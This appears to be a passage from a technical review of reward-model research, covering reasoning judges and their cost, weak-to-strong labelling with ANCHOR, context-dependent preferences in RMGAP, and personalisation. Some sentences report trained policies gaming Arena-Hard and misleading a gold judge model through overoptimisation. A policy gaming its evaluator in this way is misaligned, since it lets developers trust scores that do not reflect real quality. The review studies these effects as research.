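When the team trained reward models on verdicts alone, agreement between the models' reasons and human reasons declined. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, which raised agreement from 25% to 37%. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 7 points over training on verdicts alone, and the resulting policy did 7% better at creative writing on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues' policy gamed Arena-Hard, so the accuracy gain is more convincing than the policy gain. The method also needs people to write reasons, which reduces the saving in human labour.

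### What a benchmark gain can support

These results limit what developers can conclude from a high score on unfamiliar test data. Such a score, like LatentRM's on RM-Bench, is good evidence that a reward model can rank a new but fixed set of responses, but little evidence that it can judge responses that a policy develops to raise the reward it receives. POLAR's ablation showed the same gap, since pre-training hardly changed preference accuracy but greatly improved the trained policy.

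For best-of-N selection, Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters. In policy training, accuracy alone does not determine the best reward model, which can also change with the policy. When they trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them, so a ranking that ignores the policy is not enough to choose one. A developer would learn more by checking accuracy on samples from the policy at several points in training.

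### The cost of each judgement

Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so judging used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

Shorter reasoning is cheaper but worked less well. They trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per judgement | Agreement with gold model |
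|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

For a million responses, the judge would write 43 million tokens at low effort and nearly a billion at high effort. Policies trained with the low-effort judge overoptimised more severely. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but on average still scored below those trained with the high-effort judge. However, some of the high-effort advantage came from misleading the gold model, so it is unclear how much the extra tokens improved real quality.

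Comparing responses in pairs takes even more compute. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that scored each response separately. Wang and colleagues' RRC method compares responses with fixed anchors, which they present as a way to limit how fast the number of comparisons grows with group size. With eight anchors, though, a group of eight responses needs 64 comparisons, and the method needs fewer comparisons than checking every pair only when the group has more than 17 responses.

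The extra computation for reasoning is easier to justify when each judgement stays in use for longer. A developer who filters a dataset or labels preference pairs runs the reasoning once and can then train a discriminative model that takes less computation to run, much as Skywork did with its language-model labellers. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning must be repeated at every step, and the evidence so far doesn't show that it reliably produces a better policy than a larger judge that answers immediately.

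## Cheap labels and unfamiliar preferences

Developers can also save on labels by having a small model label the data for a larger one. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the larger model often becomes more accurate than the one that taught it, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. The effect matters beyond saving money, because the small model can stand in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. Most later tests took their training and test data from the same source, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the larger model keeps its advantage on other datasets.

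### A small teacher and a large student

Le and colleagues split each preference dataset's training pairs in half. A small reward model, the teacher, learns from the true labels on one half. For each pair in the other half, it then estimates the probability q that response A is better than response B. A larger reward model, the student, learns only from these estimates. If p is the student's own probability for A, its loss is

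−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q, so a student that fitted its training data perfectly would copy the teacher's mistakes. It can do better when the mistakes are harder to learn than the pattern behind the correct verdicts. Unlike a model that learns from its own labels, the student has a teacher that stays fixed during training. The method halves the number of true labels needed, but the teacher still requires some (between about 3,900 and 57,700 here).

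Three of the datasets cover helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three cover harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Datasets differ widely even within a category: preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback while people labelled the other two helpfulness datasets.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model taught an 8-billion one, and a 1.7-billion Qwen3 model taught an 8-billion one. The team tested each student on its home dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, for a total of 12 home tests and 24 transfer tests.

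They compared plain training on the teacher's labels with two existing refinements. One adds a loss that favours confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's errors. The other, SEAM, has the large model write principles and reasons for judging each pair before the small model chooses the label.

### Gains at home and elsewhere

Le and colleagues use three measures:

gain at home = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on the home dataset

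gain elsewhere = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on another dataset

net transfer = gain elsewhere − any loss at home

For example, a Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 scored 62.91% on Anthropic Helpful, 9.95 points above its teacher's 52.96%. On HelpSteer3 itself, it scored 58.36%, 15.67 points below the teacher's 74.03%. Its net transfer is therefore 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72 points. This measure gives equal weight to losses on the training dataset and gains on other datasets, which would not suit a developer who only needs the model for other datasets. The example also shows that a large gain can mean little when the teacher is barely better than chance.

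Some students improved on the dataset they were trained on but not on another. With SEAM, the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 3.4 points on that dataset but lost 8.5 on Anthropic Harmless. With the confidence loss, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.3 points on that dataset but lost 0.3 on RAIL. With plain training, it gained 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless and none on RAIL.

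Averages of the published accuracies are less alarming. The table includes students trained on true labels and on ANCHOR, the team's own method.

| Student's training | Average gain at home | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, plain | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Teacher's labels, confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Teacher's labels, SEAM | −6.5 | 0.8 |
| Teacher's labels, ANCHOR | 2.3 | 3.4 |
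| True labels | 2.2 | 3.6 |

For every method, the student's average advantage over its teacher was larger on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfer tests. Gains on the training dataset therefore don't reliably predict how well a student will transfer to a particular dataset, but weak labels don't generally make transfer fail.

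The students still did much worse than models trained for the target dataset. With plain training, they scored on average 6.37 points below a model of the same size trained on the target's own true labels. Students trained on true labels from the home dataset were 5.22 points behind. Changing the dataset therefore lowered scores over four times as much as the cheap labels, which account for the other 1.15 points.

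Le and colleagues' teachers only labelled familiar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied a riskier case, where the teacher labels data unlike its own training data. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then used its labels for corrupted photographs to train a stronger model. The stronger model ended up worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Using several teachers and learning how much to trust each one reduced the problem. A developer who uses a cheap labeller in a new field faces the same risk.

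### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset damages features that would have been useful on others. ANCHOR therefore penalises changes in the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. It compares them with those of a frozen copy of the original model:

loss = weak-label loss + λ(D(A) + D(B))

D(y) = (1/(dT)) Σₜ ‖hₜ − h⁰ₜ‖²

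Here T is the number of tokens in response y, d is the length of each hidden state, and hₜ and h⁰ₜ are the final-layer states of the student and the frozen copy at token t. D is therefore the average squared difference between corresponding values in the two models' states. With λ = 0.0001, changing every value by 10 would make each D equal to 100 and add 0.02 to the loss. The frozen copy is needed only in training, which takes about 14% longer with it.

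ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the comparisons count some results twice. Each student contributes one gain on familiar preferences, two gains on unfamiliar preferences and two net transfers. ANCHOR never lost accuracy on familiar preferences, so its net transfer always equals its gain on unfamiliar ones. Six of its published gains on unfamiliar preferences also don't match the published accuracies, with differences of up to 0.9 points. The averages are a better summary. ANCHOR was about a point more accurate than plain training on both familiar and unfamiliar preferences, and came close to training on true labels.

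Simpler methods gave part of the benefit. The team compared them fully in only one setting, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. There, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8 points, while ANCHOR raised it to 8.2. Penalising changes in the model's weights gained more than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9) but only 4.2 on Anthropic Helpful. This comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR, because the team had chosen λ on HelpSteer3.

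ANCHOR's clearest failure was a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful:

| Model trained on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.4 |
| Student, plain | 59.4 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 56.8 |
| Student, ANCHOR with λ 100 times larger | 54.3 |
| Student, true labels | 58.4 |
| Student, SEAM | 67.6 |

Weak labels can't be the main cause, since the student also did worse than its teacher when trained on true labels. Keeping the student closer to the original model lowered its performance further. The two datasets' annotators probably preferred different things, so even careful labelling of HelpSteer3 wouldn't show what Anthropic's annotators wanted. SEAM may have done better because its labels depend partly on the large model's own principles.

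The idea of protecting hidden states is older. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from evidence that a new, randomly initialised scoring layer can distort what a model learned in pre-training. They kept the original output layer alongside the scoring layer and trained it to predict the text of preferred responses:

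loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

The text loss lets the hidden states change freely as long as the model can still generate text from them. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 78.3% on RewardBench with the text loss and 68.2% without it. Even with 400,000 pairs, the model scored only 76.3% without the text loss. Freezing the hidden states gave the lowest accuracy on familiar data, so they need to change somewhat.

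Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The gold score began to fall early in training with ordinary reward models but kept rising with theirs. Even after they reversed a quarter of the training labels, the gold score with their method showed no significant decline. Le and colleagues did not train policies or compare ANCHOR with Yang and colleagues' method. When their Llama reward models chose the best of four responses on UltraFeedback, ANCHOR was right 2.2 percentage points more often than plain training. The text loss does not reliably help either, since it made GRAM's smaller discriminative baseline worse.

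### When the prompt expresses the preference

Le and colleagues' datasets differ in prompts, response lengths and annotators, so their tests can't show which difference hurts performance. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes only the preference expressed in the prompt.

They built 1,097 items from public prompts in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four responses in different styles, defined by five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two styles must differ by at least 8 levels in total. A language model then read all four responses and, for each one, wrote a new request describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. Each request also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

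One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". Someone preparing legal documents needs a short, formal definition, while someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers needs a long, conversational explanation. The two styles differ by 17 levels in total.

Two language models checked the items, a third model settled disagreements, and people inspected 20% of the items. Programs checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems so that the four responses would differ in style but not in correctness.

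The main measure is how often a reward model gives the intended response the highest score of the four. A reward model that ignored the request would choose the same response all four times, so its accuracy would be exactly 25%. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, some of which use the same language model in different ways. The table shows the accuracies of seven of them in per cent.

| Model | Method of judging | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
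|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235B | Ranks all four in writing | 53.4 | 43.3 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Discriminative | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Discriminative | 51.2 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Probability of answering "yes, this is good" | 50.9 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 49.9 | 44.3 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Discriminative | 42.7 | 38.3 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
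| Tulu 3, 8B | Implicit reward from DPO | 32.4 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Writes a score from 1 to 10 | 25.6 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 20.0 |

The 235-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 49.27%, but an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model almost matched it. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the Qwen version on standard benchmarks but did worse here in all four domains, so standard benchmarks evidently measure something other than attention to the request.

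Discriminative models generally did worst on reasoning, which Zhou and Li suggest is because mathematics and code leave less room for differences in style. Many generative models did worst on writing, where responses average over 1,400 tokens. Models that write a score from 1 to 10 can fall below 25% because they often give several responses the same score, and a tie for first place counts as a failure.

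### The effect of paraphrase

Zhou and Li also measured how often a reward model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a request. The Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did so 58% of the time and the 235-billion-parameter model 16% of the time, although their accuracies were almost equal. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranked all four responses in writing, it was consistent less than 2% of the time.

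These figures exaggerate the practical problem, since swapping third and fourth place counts as inconsistent even if the winner stays the same. The models that write out their rankings also receive the responses in random order, so some of their inconsistency may come from the order and not the wording. The two DPO models were consistent 56% and 59% of the time, but high consistency isn't necessarily good, since a model that ignored every request would be perfectly consistent.

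### Poor generalisation, or one shared preference?

A low score on RMGAP could mean that reward models generalise badly, or that developers built them for one shared preference. Ordinary preference data rarely record what the annotator assumed about the user. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that Bradley–Terry training combines these hidden assumptions by the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks each option by its average success against the others. A reward model trained this way learns an average verdict and gets little information about when that verdict should change.

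Pitis and colleagues separate two sources of error. A reward model may misjudge what the user wants, or it may know what the user wants and still judge badly. If c is the true context and ĉ is the one the model assumes, then

total error ≤ |true gap − model's gap given c| + |model's gap given c − model's gap given ĉ|

where each gap is the difference in value between two responses. Suppose a simple explanation is worth 2 points more than a technical one to a beginner. If the prompt says that the user is a beginner, the model puts the gap at 1.5. If the prompt doesn't, the model assumes an expert and puts the gap at −1. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgement and 2.5 from the wrong assumption.

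To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, along with two contexts for each pair that reverse which response is preferred. Without a context, a model's accuracy on these pairs should be close to 50%. They tested an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after training it on about 34,000 examples, including many such reversals. The last row uses another team's dataset.

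| Context supplied | Ordinary model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| A sentence naming the criterion | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| A scenario implying the criterion | 74.9 | 96.2 |
| System prompts from another dataset | 67.9 | 78.7 |

The ordinary model followed a named criterion fairly well, but did worse when it had to infer the criterion from a scenario. RMGAP's prompts are of this harder kind, because they describe a need without naming a style. Training helped a great deal and did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench. The gain was smaller on the other team's data, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to GPT-4's examples.

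Ordinary reward models also override instructions. When the context asked for higher ratings for poor responses, a model that followed the instruction would have matched Chatbot Arena users' votes well below 50% of the time. The ordinary model matched them 65% of the time, and even the trained model matched them 52% of the time.

Much of the shortfall on RMGAP is therefore a real failure to generalise, since the prompt contains the information needed, but suitable training data can probably reduce it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains a generative reward model to judge by whatever principle the developer writes. The developer must choose the principle but does not need new preference labels for each one.

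Preferences that the prompt doesn't express are a different problem, because a reward model can't generalise to a standard it has no way of knowing. This may explain Le and colleagues' failure on Anthropic Helpful, and perhaps WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests. *Personalized RewardBench* supports the distinction. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right response at most 75.9% of the time without information about the user, but 98% to 99% of the time when given the user's true criteria. Gemini 3 Flash had written the responses from those criteria, which may have made the task easier. Simply adding the user's past questions to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate.

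A few examples can supply some of the missing information. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a user's profile from labelled comparisons and gave the profile to their trained reward model. Accuracy averaged 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. The five users were simulated. Real people's preferences are less consistent, so inferring them might require more examples.

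It is also unclear how much a policy improves when its reward model judges individual preferences better. RMGAP includes no policy training. *Personalized RewardBench* includes PPO training with six reward models and reports that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts the results. But the rank correlation was only 0.37, and the least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters and was trained without a KL penalty, so overoptimisation may have affected the ranking more than how well the reward models judged individual preferences.
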